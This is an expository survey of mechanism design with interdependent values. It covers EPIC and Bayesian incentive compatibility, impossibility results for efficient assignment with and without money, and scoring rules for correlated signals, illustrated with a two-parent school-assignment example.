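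When the object is worth p1 + c1·c2 to buyer 1 and p2 + c1·c2 to buyer 2, buyer 2's value on buyer 1's pivotal curve is highest at c1 = 1, where it equals p2 + c2. So buyer 1's price is p2 + c2, and buyer 2's is p1 + c1. If (p1, c1) = (0.9, 0.5) and (p2, c2) = (0.3, 0.4), the object is worth 1.10 to buyer 1, who pays 0.70 for it. It is worth only 0.50 to buyer 2, whose price is 1.40.

Bikhchandani proves that these prices never lead both buyers to claim the object, and that when it sells, it goes to the buyer who values it most. But when the buyers' values are close, it does not sell. With signals of (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4), the object is worth 0.66 and 0.56 to the two buyers, but their prices are 0.80 and 0.90, so neither buys. Each price has to allow for the highest value the other buyer could have on a whole curve of signals, so it is often too high.

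The seller can sell more often by charging buyer 1 only p2 + c2², and buyer 2 only p1 + c1². Bikhchandani proves that no EPIC mechanism improves on these prices for some signals without doing worse for others. But the object now sometimes goes to the buyer who values it less. If buyer 1's signal is (0.5, 0.2) and buyer 2's is (0.4, 0.8), the object is worth 0.66 to buyer 1 and 0.56 to buyer 2. Buyer 2 gets it because her price is only 0.54, while buyer 1's price is 1.04, more than the object is worth to him. If all four numbers are independent and uniform, the rules compare as follows.

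| Rule | Object unsold | Average value created |
|---|---|---|
| Always give it to buyer 1 | Never | 0.75 |
| Price is the other buyer's p + c | 39% of the time | 0.60 |
| Price is the other buyer's p + c² | 12% of the time | 0.82 |
| Efficient rule (not EPIC) | Never | 0.92 |

In this example, the mechanism that never picks the wrong buyer creates less value than a rule that ignores the buyers altogether. Its advantage is that the winner has no reason to resell to the loser. The second set of prices does better than a constant rule, but gains only about two fifths of what full efficiency would add. Jehiel and Moldovanu accept that Bikhchandani's result is an exception to the theorem, but describe his rule as "very inefficient".

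They also class his setting as non-generic, which is correct on their definition, because buyers whose value functions are picked at random from all possible ones will almost always care at least slightly about what others receive. Bikhchandani replies that economists have good reason to assume that people care only about their own goods. If buyers do care a tiny amount about each other's, his mechanism is still approximately EPIC, just as many other results in economics would then be only approximately true.

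### When every place must be filled

People in an assignment problem normally care only about their own object, so Bikhchandani's argument seems to apply. He extends the construction to several objects when each buyer wants only one. The seller calculates a separate price for every buyer and object, so that at most one buyer values each object above her own price for it. Each buyer then takes the object that gives her the largest gain, or nothing, and no two buyers choose the same object.

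In his example, two objects, a and b, are for sale to three buyers. When buyer 1 has a strong taste for a, she gets a for 0.56 and buyer 3 gets b for 0.475. When she has a strong taste for b instead, she gets b for 0.64 and buyer 2 gets a for 0.35. The assignment therefore responds to what buyers know. But when buyer 1 has a strong taste for both, she gains 0.56 by buying b and 0.54 by buying a, so she takes b. Object a goes unsold even though it is worth 0.60 to buyer 2, because buyer 1's report raises buyer 2's price for it to 1.15.

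A seller can leave objects unsold more easily than a school district can leave children without a school. In the running example, two children must share out two places, so the only outcomes are the two possible assignments. Both parents care which one the district chooses, and the 2006 theorem applies in full. If b had a spare place, the district could use Bikhchandani's construction, with each parent's gain from a in place of a buyer's value, and send both children to b when the gains were close. The district would then have to justify leaving the place at a empty when both parents prefer a.

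With more parents and exactly enough places, no parent can change schools unless at least one other parent does too. So wherever a parent's report changes her own school, another parent whose school changes at the same point must also be indifferent, and their rates of substitution must again match. The theorem does not rule out every responsive rule. For example, a third parent who always gets school c could still decide which of the others gets a, but this rule does not use each parent's information to choose her own child's school.

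This problem is less serious when values are nearly additively separable. A district that gives school a to the parent with the higher p + c then leaves parents only a little to gain by lying. But suppose one parent has heard that school a may soon open a music department, and the other knows how good its music teacher would be. How much each parent's information matters then depends on what the other knows, and no single price formula will suit every case.

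## Can objects be assigned efficiently without money?

A school district that cannot charge for places can still aim for Pareto efficiency. In the running example, Pareto efficiency determines the assignment only in Sab and Sba. With private values, serial dictatorship achieves Pareto efficiency in dominant strategies.

With interdependent values, there are two ways to run serial dictatorship. The district could let agent 1 choose a school using only her own signal, but she may regret her choice once she learns agent 2's. Or it could ask both parents for their signals and give agent 1 the school that is better for her given both. If the parents are truthful, the result is Pareto efficient and agent 1 has no reason to lie, but agent 2 does. When the signals are (0.6, 0.5), agent 1 gains 0.10 from a and gets it. Agent 2 would gain 0.05 from a, and she can get it by reporting 0.2 instead of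 0.5, which makes agent 1 appear to prefer b.

Che and colleagues prove that, under conditions the example meets, no mechanism without money is both Pareto efficient and ex post incentive compatible (EPIC).

### A walk around the crossing point

If such a mechanism existed, we could trace what it does at five pairs of signals near the point where the parents' indifference lines cross, changing only one parent's signal at each step.

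| Signals | Whose signal changed | u1 | u2 | Who gets a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | | 0.025 | −0.025 | Agent 1, by efficiency |
| (0.70, 0.45) | Agent 1's | 0.175 | 0.050 | Agent 1, by EPIC |
| (0.70, 0.70) | Agent 2's | 0.300 | 0.300 | Agent 1, by EPIC |
| (0.45, 0.70) | Agent 1's | 0.050 | 0.175 | Agent 1, by EPIC |
| (0.45, 0.55) | Agent 2's | −0.025 | 0.025 | Agent 1 by EPIC, but agent 2 by efficiency |

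At (0.55, 0.45) the parents want different schools, so agent 1 must get school a. When her signal rises to 0.70, she still prefers a. If the mechanism now gave her school b, she would report 0.55 and get a, so it must still give her a.

Next, agent 2's signal rises from 0.45 to 0.70. She prefers a at both signals and gets b at 0.45. If the mechanism gave her a at 0.70, she would report 0.70 when her signal was 0.45, so she must still get b. The last two steps repeat the argument for each agent in turn. At (0.45, 0.55), agent 1 therefore gets a and agent 2 gets b, although each prefers the other's object, so the assignment is inefficient.

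Lotteries do not help, because the same steps keep agent 1's chance of getting a at 100%. Similar steps connect the other signal pairs in the square. For example, if agent 2's signal falls from 0.45 to 0.30 while agent 1's stays at 0.55, agent 1 switches from preferring a to preferring b, but agent 2 prefers b throughout, so the assignment cannot change. An EPIC mechanism must therefore give agent 1 the same chance of a for all signals, except perhaps where an agent is exactly indifferent. The district can only fix the assignment in advance or draw lots.

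With interdependent valuations, one agent's signal can change another agent's ranking without changing her own. When agent 1's signal rises from 0.55 to 0.70, for example, agent 2's ranking changes but agent 1's does not. The district would like to respond to this change, but it can learn of it only from agent 1's report. Agent 1 is a parent who wants a in both cases, so she would send whichever report got her a. With private values, agent 2's ranking could change only when her own signal did, and she would then be happy to report the change.

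Money would break the chain in the middle. When agent 2's signal is 0.70 and agent 1's falls from 0.70 to 0.45, agent 1's gain from object a falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The generalised VCG mechanism charges 0.30 for the object in both cases, so she is no longer willing to buy it. Without a price, an agent claims the object she prefers, however slight her preference.

The walk also requires that parents can have the signals it passes through. If each signal can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the district can give a to a parent with a signal of 1 when the other's is 0, and toss a coin in every other case. This rule is both Pareto efficient and EPIC. If signals come in tenths, the impossibility returns, because the walk can go from (0.6, 0.4) through (0.8, 0.4), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.6).

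### More agents and almost private values

Che and colleagues' first theorem extends the result to any number of agents and an equal number of objects. It even rules out mechanisms that are only *weakly* EPIC. Such a mechanism may leave an agent unable to say whether a lie would give her a better lottery, as long as no lie gives her one that is better on every count (her chance of her favourite object, of one of her top two, and so on). The theorem has three conditions:

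- *Interdependence*: when an agent is indifferent between two objects, a small change in any other agent's signal can break the tie.
- *Rich domain*: for some pair of agents, some objects a and b, and some signals of everyone else, the pair rank a and b above all other objects and everyone else ranks them last. Within the pair, all four combinations of favourites can occur.
- *Connectedness*: take all the signals at which a particular one of the pair ranks a first and the other ranks a and b on top in either order, with everyone else still ranking both last. It is possible to move gradually between any two of these without leaving the set. The same holds with the pair's roles reversed.

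The argument relies mainly on the rich domain condition, which reduces the problem to two agents and two objects, a and b. If an agent outside the pair held a, one of the pair would hold something other than a or b, and those two agents would both gain by swapping. So an efficient mechanism must give a and b to the pair, which leaves the district with the two-parent problem again.

Suppose there are three parents and three schools. Each parent estimates how much her child would benefit from a demanding school, giving her own signal a weight of 0.9 and each of the others' a weight of 0.05. If her estimate is w, school a is worth 4w + 1 to her, b is worth 3w + 1.5, and c is worth w + 2. She ranks the schools a, b, c when w is above 0.5 and c, b, a when it is below 0.25. If parent 3's signal is 0, her estimate cannot exceed 0.10, so she should get c. The other two parents' signals can then change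 one at a time, as before, from (0.54, 0.52) to (0.70, 0.52), (0.70, 0.70), (0.52, 0.70) and finally (0.52, 0.54). Efficiency requires parent 1 to get a at the first pair of signals and b at the last, but EPIC again rules out this change. Che and colleagues construct examples of this kind for any number of schools.

Each parent's signal here is a single number. The impossibility results in the previous section, which allowed payments, needed signals with several dimensions. Kojima and Yamashita point out that one dimension is enough for impossibility when there are no payments. The interdependence can also be as weak as we like. If the weight on the other parent's evidence in the two-parent example were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the walk would start closer to the crossing point but would still end in a contradiction.

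It is fair to ask whether such a small amount of interdependence can really matter. Let the weight be w, and adjust the constant so that a parent with a signal of 0.5 is still indifferent on average:

u1 = s1 + w·s2 − (1 + w)/2,

with u2 defined in the same way. Assume independent, uniform signals, and compare two simple rules. A fixed assignment is EPIC, but sometimes leaves both parents wanting to swap. If agent 1 instead gets the school she prefers on her own evidence, she may wish afterwards that she had lied.

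| Weight on the other's evidence | How often both parents want to swap under a fixed assignment | Most that agent 1 could gain by lying if she gets her preferred school |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (private values) | 25% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 24.75% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 (the running example) | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

Insisting on exact EPIC sacrifices the most efficiency when agents have the least to gain from lying. At a weight of 0.01, the district would have to ignore what parents know and miss a mutually beneficial swap almost a quarter of the time. Few designers would accept that to prevent lies worth at most 0.005. In the published version of their article, Che and colleagues show that approximate Pareto efficiency is possible if truth-telling need only be approximately optimal ex post.

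At the other extreme, when each parent gives the other's evidence full weight, they always agree on which school is better, so no swap can help both and any fixed assignment is Pareto efficient. The impossibility matters most in practice between these extremes. In the running example, the missed swaps would be worth about 0.15 to each parent on average, and agent 1 could have a regret of up to 0.25 if she were allowed to choose on her own evidence.

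### A third agent with nothing at stake

With three agents, the theorem still rules out full efficiency, but it allows the arrangement mentioned earlier, in which agent 3 always gets school c and decides which of the other two gets school a. Agents 1 and 2 cannot affect the outcome, and agent 3 does not care which of them gets a, so nobody gains by lying.

This could be useful if agent 3 knew something relevant, such as that school a's teaching suits one child better than the other. But she is indifferent between telling the truth and lying. If she is a friend of agent 1, or agent 1 offers her a small favour, she has a reason to report whatever gets agent 1 the better school.

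To exclude such arrangements, Che and colleagues define *ex post group incentive compatibility*, which requires that no group can manipulate the mechanism. A group can manipulate it if, by misreporting together, its members can change what at least one of them gets without making any of them unambiguously worse off. When agents 1 and 2 both prefer a, whichever of them does not get it can form such a group with agent 3, who helps her partner without harming herself.

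Che and colleagues' second theorem shows that a mechanism no group can manipulate must choose the same assignment, or the same lottery over assignments, at all signals that leave nobody indifferent between two objects. It keeps the interdependence condition but replaces the other two. Every possible combination of rankings must now occur at some signals, and it must be possible to move gradually between any two sets of signals that produce the same strict rankings.

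The proof again changes signals one step at a time. At each step, one agent's signal changes but her ranking does not, and at most one other agent swaps two adjacent objects in her ranking. The agent whose signal changes must keep the same object or lottery, since otherwise she could gain by lying alone. Every other agent whose ranking stays the same must also keep hers, since otherwise she and the agent whose signal changes could gain by lying together. If one agent's ranking does change, she receives whatever the others do not, so her assignment stays the same too.

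Because the proof considers only individuals and pairs, a designer cannot avoid the result by arguing that large groups are unlikely to collude. The requirement is still strong. If the mechanism uses lotteries, for example, a joint lie counts as a manipulation even when the new lottery is better for a member of the group in some respects and worse in others. But Che and colleagues point out that many efficient mechanisms meet the requirement when values are private, so its strength alone does not explain the theorem, which holds however weak the interdependence is.

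The last step of the proof gives the remaining agent whatever is left, so it requires the mechanism to assign every object. If the district could leave places empty, it could give agent 1 the school that is best for her in light of everyone's reports, and give the others nothing. The others would then have no reason to lie, alone or together. If school b had a second place, the district could do this less harshly. It could always send agent 2 to b, and send agent 1 to whichever school the two reports showed to be better for her. The place at a would then stay empty whenever agent 1 preferred b, even if agent 2 wanted it. Che and colleagues note that leaving objects unassigned still achieves little. Without lotteries, a mechanism that groups cannot manipulate can change only one agent's object between any two sets of signals.

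### Houses, marriages and committees

In a housing market, unlike in the school example, each agent already owns a house and can refuse to trade. With private values and strict preferences, top trading cycles is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. Fujinaka and Miyakawa (2020), in *Ex-post incentive compatible and individually rational assignments in housing markets*, suppose instead that each house has high or low quality and that only its owner knows which. They require EPIC and ex post individual rationality, which means that no owner ends up with a house she likes less than her own, given the true quality of every house. If the range of possible preferences is rich enough, only the rule under which nobody ever trades meets both requirements.

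The reason is much the same as in a market for used cars whose faults only the sellers know. Suppose two owners each prefer the other's location, but would move only to a high-quality house. House 1 is high quality. Both owners want to swap if house 2 is too, but only owner 2 does if it is low quality. If a rule swapped the houses whenever both were high quality, owner 2 would gain by claiming that a low-quality house was high quality. Since owner 1 must be able to keep her house when house 2 is low quality, the rule cannot allow the swap even when house 2 is high quality.

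Fujinaka and Miyakawa assume that owners can refuse a trade, so they do not need to assume efficiency. The walk in the school example required finely varied signals, but here trade breaks down even when each owner's signal about her house has only two possible values. A district may therefore face a harder problem when it lets families keep their current places and asks them to describe those schools to others than when it assigns places from scratch.

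In two-sided matching, where both sides have preferences, economists usually ask for stability instead of Pareto efficiency. A matching is stable if nobody has an unacceptable partner and no two people prefer each other to their partners. Pourpouneh, Ramezanian and Sen (2020), in *The Marriage Problem with Interdependent Preferences*, consider a model in which everyone knows how each woman ranks the men, but whether she finds a man acceptable depends on the men's preferences, which are private information. They prove that no matching rule is both EPIC and ex post stable.

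More rules are possible when the matching need not be stable. Pourpouneh and colleagues look for EPIC rules that never give anyone an unacceptable partner and are *nonbossy*, meaning that nobody can change another person's partner without changing her own. The rules that qualify are modified priority rules, which are related to serial dictatorship. So responsive rules exist in this setting even without an agent who decides for others. The interdependence is more limited than in the school example, because other people's information affects only whether a match is acceptable, not how a woman ranks the men.

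Committees face the problem in its plainest form, because everyone has to live with the same decision. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, begin with two people choosing between a safe option, worth zero to both, and a risky one, worth

θi + βθj

to person i. Each person's signal θ lies between −1 and 1. With private values (β = 0) or full agreement (β = 1), the committee can use the rule "take the risk only if both of us are better off". For any β in between, only constant rules are EPIC.

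Their general theorem covers any number of people, any finite number of options and signals of any dimension, as long as the rule uses no lotteries. Only constant rules are EPIC if, wherever someone is indifferent between two options, a small change in another person's information can tip one of the indifferent people, and those two people do not agree completely about the options at nearby signals. This holds even if the designer worries only about small lies. Feng and colleagues conclude that real committees' decisions probably depend on what members believe about one another's information.

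The two-parent school example is a collective decision of this kind, but a larger assignment problem usually is not. A parent whose child goes to school c in either case is indifferent about who gets school a, regardless of what anyone learns, so the theorem's conditions fail and the three-agent loophole is available. Feng and colleagues add that allocative externalities can remove this loophole. If students care which dormitory rooms their friends get, a student who decides between two friends cares about the outcome.

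Lotteries create another gap when there are at least three options. Feng and colleagues set β at 1/2 and add a third option, P, which is worth −1 to both people. The committee chooses the risky option with probability (4 + 2θ1 + 2θ2)/11, P with probability (θ1² + θ1θ2 + θ2²)/11, and the safe option otherwise. When both signals are 0, it chooses the risky option with probability 4/11 and never chooses P. When both are 1, it chooses the risky option with probability 8/11 and P with probability 3/11.

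Suppose person 1 exaggerates her signal by a small amount d. The chance of the risky option rises by 2d/11, which is worth (2θ1 + θ2)d/11 to her. The chance of P rises by (2θ1 + θ2)d/11 + d²/11, and P lowers her payoff by 1 whenever it occurs. She loses d²/11 overall, whether d is positive or negative. The risk of a bad outcome deters misreporting, as a payment would. A district could perhaps use the risk of a place in an unpopular school similarly, to tell eager parents from lukewarm ones. But Che and colleagues' first theorem limits what the district could gain, because it covers lotteries and holds even when agents compare them by expected value.

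### Where the impossibility stops

These results make such different assumptions that it is hard to see what they have in common. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2022), in *Restricted environments and incentive compatibility in interdependent values models*, look for a shared structure and call it *knitness*. They consider walks in which each step changes one agent's signal without lowering a fixed outcome x relative to any other outcome in that agent's ranking. If an EPIC mechanism chooses x at the start of such a walk, it must still choose x at the end.

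Consider two different outcomes, x and z, each at its own set of signals. If walks of this kind lead from both starting points to the same signals, no EPIC mechanism can choose x at one start and z at the other, since it would have to choose both x and z where the walks meet. An environment is knit if such walks exist for every pair of starting points with different outcomes, and only constant mechanisms are then EPIC. The five-point walk in the school example consists of two shorter walks that meet at (0.70, 0.70). One starts at (0.55, 0.45) with agent 1 holding a, and the other starts at (0.45, 0.55) with agent 2 holding a.

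An environment can be knit without continuous signals or smooth values. Barberà and colleagues give an example with two agents who each have only two possible signals. An environment with private values is knit only if nobody's ranking ever varies. When a mechanism chooses between two outcomes, a non-constant EPIC mechanism exists exactly when the environment is not knit for those two. With more outcomes, such a mechanism may not exist even if the environment is not knit.

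The theorem needs an extra condition when agents can be indifferent. In assignment problems, agents are indifferent between any two assignments that give them the same object. Barberà and colleagues call the condition *respectfulness*. Roughly, an agent may not change the outcome for others while leaving herself as well off as before. This rules out the mechanism in which the agent with a guaranteed place decides between the other two.

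They also define a weaker property, *partial knitness*, which requires comparing fewer pairs of outcomes and signals. In partially knit environments, every respectful EPIC mechanism is also safe against groups. It is therefore Pareto efficient among the outcomes it ever chooses, although this is also true of a constant mechanism. House allocation with private values is partially knit, and serial dictatorship is both safe against groups and fully efficient there. Some interdependent environments are also partially knit.

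In a 2019 draft, Barberà and colleagues describe the frontier between impossibility and possibility as "surprisingly thin", because the same signals can lead to either result depending on how they affect preferences. In the school example, a small change may be enough. Suppose agent 2 has an older child at school a, and nothing agent 1 has learned would alter agent 2's opinion of it. Values are still interdependent because agent 1 gives agent 2's evidence half weight, but agent 2 now knows her own ranking. The district can let her choose first and give agent 1 the other school. Agent 2 then has a dominant strategy, agent 1 has nothing to report, and the assignment is Pareto efficient.

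The same idea works with more parents if influence runs in only one direction. Suppose parent 1's values depend only on her own signal, parent 2's on the signals of parents 1 and 2, and parent 3's on all three. The district collects the signals and runs serial dictatorship in that order, choosing the best remaining school for each parent given the reports that affect her values. Parent 1's report may change which school parent 2 gets, but only after parent 1's own school is chosen, so she has no reason to lie. The rule is EPIC and, with strict rankings, Pareto efficient.

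Che and colleagues' interdependence condition excludes this case because it requires every agent's signal to matter to every other agent. A district might approximate the one-way pattern by letting families with direct experience of the schools choose before newcomers. That order would draw the usual complaint that it is unfair, and the families who choose first could still misreport to help a friend get into a good school.

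## What is possible without money if truth need only be best on average?

Without money, no mechanism in the running example is both Pareto efficient and ex post incentive compatible (EPIC). If the district requires only Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), a simple mechanism is Pareto efficient. Each parent names a school. If they name different schools, each gets her choice, and if they name the same school, the district tosses a coin to decide who gets it.

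This is the coin-toss rule from the section on dominant strategies, where it achieved three quarters of the possible gain in total value. It loses nothing by the weaker Pareto standard. With independent, uniform signals, naming *a* instead of *b* raises a parent's chance of getting *a* by one half, whatever the other parent names, so she does best to name *a* when her signal is above 0.5 and *b* when it is below.

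The result is efficient because agents who want different schools always have signals on opposite sides of 0.5. If s1 is 0.5 or less, agent 1 prefers a only when agent 2's evidence is so good that agent 2 prefers a as well. So in Sab agent 1 names a and agent 2 names b, and in Sba they do the reverse.

Either parent may still regret her answer once she learns the other's signal, but BIC allows that.

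### When taking turns fails

With uniform signals, the district could drop the coin and let agent 1 choose first. She would take a if her signal is above 0.5 and b if it is below, and the resulting assignment would also be Pareto efficient. But this depends on the distribution of signals. If agent 2's signal averages 0.3, agent 1's expected gain from a is s1 + 0.15 − 0.75, so she picks a only if her signal is above 0.6. At (0.55, 0.45), she picks b and agent 2 is left with a, so each gets the school she likes less.

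If agent 1's signal still averages 0.5, the district can solve the problem by reversing the order so that agent 2 chooses first. Agent 2 then takes school a if agent 2's signal is above 0.5 and school b if it is below, and the outcome is efficient. If agent 1's signal averages 0.7, neither order works. Agent 2 would expect a high signal from agent 1 and take school a with any signal above 0.4, so at (0.55, 0.45) the schools again go to the wrong parents.

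Che and colleagues solve this problem by adjusting the lottery. Let p be agent 1's chance of getting a when both parents name a, and p′ her chance of getting a when both name b. Suppose agent 1's signal is above 0.5 nine times in ten, agent 2's is below 0.5 nine times in ten, and all values within each half are equally likely. The average signals are then 0.7 and 0.3, and the district should set both p and p′ at 0.9.

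| Agent 1 names | Agent 2 names | Agent 1's chance of a, uniform signals | Agent 1's chance of a, averages of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 | 1 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 |
| a | a | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| b | b | 0.5 | 0.9 |

To check the numbers, suppose agent 1's signal is exactly 0.5. Agent 2 names b nine times in ten, and school a is then worth 0.125 less to agent 1 than b on average, but naming a raises her chance of getting it by only 0.1. Agent 2 names a one time in ten, and a is then worth 0.125 more on average, and naming it raises her chance by 0.9. The two effects cancel, so she is indifferent between naming a and naming b. With a higher signal she gains more from a in every case and names a, and with a lower one she names b. The same calculation works for agent 2. Without the adjustment, agent 1 would name b too often, because she expects agent 2's news to be bad. The adjusted lottery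 corrects this by giving her answer most weight when agent 2's news is good.

Che and colleagues prove when such probabilities exist, assuming two agents, two objects, independent signals, single crossing, and gains from a that rise with both signals. An agent is a threshold type if its signal is at the point where the two agents' indifference lines cross. In the school example, both thresholds are 0.5. Some p and p′ make truth-telling a Bayesian equilibrium if and only if one threshold type expects a to be at least as good as b, and the other expects b to be at least as good as a.

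Che and colleagues call this condition congruence in expectation. The name could mislead, because the condition fails when both threshold types lean towards the same school. In the example, a parent with a signal of 0.5 leans towards a if the other parent's signal averages more than 0.5. So the condition requires the two parents' average signals to lie on opposite sides of 0.5, or at least one of them to equal 0.5.

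If both parents' signals have the same distribution, the condition holds only if they average exactly 0.5. Suppose both average 0.3, so that both threshold types lean towards b. The district can make one parent readier to name a by giving her answer more weight, but it must then give the other parent's answer less. Naming a instead of b raises the two threshold types' chances of getting a by a total of exactly 1, whichever school the other parent names. Their combined expected gain therefore equals the average value of a over b at the threshold. This is −0.10 under any lottery, but it would have to be zero for both types to be indifferent.

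A different mechanism would probably not help. Che and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary for any Pareto efficient BIC mechanism in which a higher report never lowers a parent's chance of getting a. Efficiency fixes the outcome in Sab and Sba, and monotonicity extends that outcome to all signals on opposite sides of the thresholds. When both signals are above the thresholds, both parents want a, so if one report gave a better chance of a, every parent in that range would make it. The lottery must therefore be the same for all of them. Che and colleagues leave open whether a non-monotonic mechanism could do better.

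In practice the loss is often tiny. Suppose both signals average 0.3, each is below 0.5 nine times in ten as before, and the district tosses a fair coin. Each parent then names school a when their signal is above 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the schools are wrongly assigned about 0.3% of the time. Even when the parents choose in turn and the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, the assignment is wrong only about 2.4% of the time. A district might reasonably accept either error rate to avoid explaining a 90% lottery to parents.

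The theorem also covers positively correlated signals, if the averages are those a threshold type would calculate from her own signal. Extending it to more objects is harder because the number of threshold types grows exponentially, although the district also has more ties to break by lottery and so more probabilities to adjust. Che and colleagues left the case of more objects open in their 2012 draft.

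### Almost truthful, almost efficient

The coin-toss rule also comes fairly close to EPIC. A parent who names the wrong school loses at most half the difference in value between the schools, because a different answer would have changed her chance of getting a by only a half. In the running example, her regret is at most 0.125, which occurs when her own signal is 0.5 and the other parent's is 0 or 1. If each parent gives the other's evidence a weight of w instead of 0.5, the maximum regret is w/4. So at a weight of 0.01, the district can have full Pareto efficiency if it tolerates gains from lying of up to 0.0025.

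Besides their result on approximate EPIC, Che and colleagues report in their published article that Pareto efficiency is attainable, at least approximately, under BIC.

Another approach keeps EPIC exact and approximates only efficiency. *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* describes a mechanism for problems such as school choice, course assignment and multi-unit auctions, with or without money. The mechanism is EPIC and, as the market grows, becomes approximately efficient and envy-free, meaning that hardly anyone would rather have what someone else received. Values may be interdependent as long as agents' signals are independent given the true state of the world. Size plausibly helps because in a large district the other parents' reports reveal almost everything about a school's quality, so the district loses little by ignoring a parent's own report when deciding what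 to offer her.

A similar idea applies when agents know things about one another. Applicants for research grants often know which of their rivals deserve one, but an applicant who wants a grant herself has a reason to understate their merits. Organisations usually give the decision to a review panel. Niemeyer and Preusser (2026), in *Optimal allocation with peer information*, show that the best mechanisms without money improve on such panels by asking the eligible applicants and using lotteries to weaken this incentive. Because finding the exact optimum is too complex to be practical, they propose simpler mechanisms based on rankings and prove them approximately optimal when agents are informationally small, meaning that no single agent's knowledge is essential for judging many of the others. A senior scientist who alone understood the work of half the applicants would violate this condition.

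### When there is enough for everyone

So far, agents have competed for places. Sometimes there is enough of a good for everyone, but people refuse it. Health authorities want as many people as possible to take a vaccine, and transplant organisations want patients to accept usable organs, but people who doubt the quality may decline. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, ask how a designer who cannot use money should maximise the number of people who accept.

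In their model, the good is equally likely to be of high or low quality. It is worth 1 to anyone who receives it if its quality is high and −1 if its quality is low. Each agent has a private estimate of the chance that quality is high, and these estimates are independent given the quality. The mechanism must be BIC, and no agent may expect to lose by taking part.

The designer could simply let each agent decide, in which case those with estimates above 1/2 accept. Or he could pool the information and give an agent the good whenever all the estimates together make high quality more likely than low. With two agents and uniform estimates, that means whenever s1 + s2 is at least 1. Sato and Shirakawa show that the best rule for the designer divides agents into three groups. Agent 1 gets

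- nothing, if her estimate is below 3/8;
- the good whenever agent 2's estimate is at least 1/4, if her own is between 3/8 and 3/4;
- the good whenever s1 + s2 is at least 1, if her own estimate is above 3/4.

Agent 2 faces the same rule with the roles reversed. The three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance that an agent receives the good | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent decides alone | 50% | 0.25 |
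| Pooled information | 50% | 0.33 |
| Best for the designer | 52.6% | 0.30 |

The extra acceptances come from the middle group. An agent with an estimate of 1/2 who is offered the good learns only that agent 2's estimate is at least 1/4. This raises her estimate to 62.5%, so she accepts. But agent 2's estimate may be 0.3, in which case the two estimates together put the chance of high quality at only 30%, and she would refuse if she knew.

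The designer gains by mixing such cases with better ones, which he can do only under BIC. Under EPIC, an agent must be content with the outcome even after she learns agent 2's estimate, and without payments the designer has no other way to influence her. Sato and Shirakawa prove that when estimates can take any value between 0 and 1, the pooled-information rule is the best he can do under EPIC.

The designer wants to hand out the good but still excludes agents with low estimates. An agent with an estimate of 0.2 would accept the good whenever agent 2's estimate was at least 0.8. However, that offer would also attract agents with estimates between 3/8 and about 0.47, who would rather receive the good rarely and be nearly sure of its quality. An agent at 3/8 who switched would cut her chance of receiving it from 70% to 16%. The designer therefore denies the good to the agent at 0.2 even when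 agent 2's estimate is 0.9 and both agents, if they shared what they knew, would want her to have it.

The three-group structure is optimal for all log-concave distributions with full support, a class that includes many bell-shaped ones. For some other distributions, which put many estimates just above 1/2, the designer can do no better than let everyone decide alone. More agents help the designer because he can infer the quality more precisely from their combined reports. With uniform estimates, the chance of receiving the good approaches 56.25% as the number of agents grows. In the limit, the designer excludes agents with estimates below 1/4 and gives everyone else the good whenever its quality is high and a third of the time when it is low.

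Sato and Shirakawa also allow for private tastes, the complication that ruled out efficiency with payments. Suppose one agent thinks high quality has a 50% chance but likes the good by an extra 0.5 whatever its quality. That agent ranks all possible offers the same way as an agent who puts the chance at 75% and has no such taste. No mechanism can separate the two, so the designer merges taste and evidence into one number and applies the same kind of rule. He loses nothing by doing so here, because he does not care which of the two agents receives the good.

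If the designer can impose a burden, such as a wait, he need not exclude anyone. He can offer pessimists the good only when others' estimates are very high, and make them wait in those cases. Optimists think those cases are more likely, so they expect a longer wait and are less tempted to pose as pessimists. Although the wait benefits nobody directly, the designer always does better with some waiting than with none if there are at least two agents and estimates can take any value between 0 and 1.

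### The need for correct beliefs

A BIC mechanism works only if the designer and the agents share correct beliefs about the distribution of signals. Suppose that, in the lottery with p = p′ = 0.9, agent 1 wrongly thinks that every value of s2 is equally likely. If she expects agent 2 to answer truthfully, she will name a whenever her signal is above 0.4. At (0.45, 0.55), both agents then name a, and agent 1 gets it with probability 0.9, although she prefers b and agent 2 prefers a. The district could make the same mistake when it sets the probabilities. It might estimate the distribution from earlier years, but a new school has no earlier data.

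The fair coin is more robust. It requires each parent to be right about the other's average signal, but not about how the other will answer, because her own answer always changes her chance of getting a by a half. Even if agent 1 learns agent 2's signal before answering, she names the school she truly prefers, and with uniform signals the outcome is still Pareto efficient.

Sato and Shirakawa's rule has no such protection, because it relies on agents not knowing what the others know. If patients could compare their doctors' opinions of an organ before deciding, those in the middle group would refuse exactly when the designer gains from their ignorance.

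## Can correlated signals restore an efficient assignment?

Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem that efficiency generally fails even under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) assumes independent signals, so an agent can infer nothing about others' evidence from her own. But when several people investigate the same thing, their findings tend to agree. If school a is good, both parents will probably have noticed, so a parent with good news should expect the other to have good news too. Parents with different news then hold different beliefs about each other, and the district can tell them apart by offering bets on what the other parent will report. Such bets reward truthful reporting only on average, so they help under BIC but not under ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC).

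### Paying parents to predict each other

To give the running example correlated signals, suppose that school a is good or poor with equal probability, and each parent has news about it that is right 80% of the time. The parents' errors are independent. A parent with good news thinks the school is good with probability 0.8, so she expects the other parent to have good news with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

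The district asks both parents for their news. Each report implies a prediction about the other parent's report, and the district pays for accurate predictions. Under the *spherical scoring rule*, the reward is

δ × (probability that her report implied for what the other parent reported) / √(sum of the squares of all the probabilities it implied),

where δ is a scale that the district chooses. Here the square root is √(0.68² + 0.32²), or 0.752. A parent receives 0.905δ if the two reports match and 0.426δ if they don't. When the other parent is truthful, the truth matches 68% of the time and earns 0.752δ on average, while a lie matches 32% of the time and earns 0.579δ. Truth therefore beats a lie by about 0.172δ, and the district can make this difference as large as it likes by raising δ.

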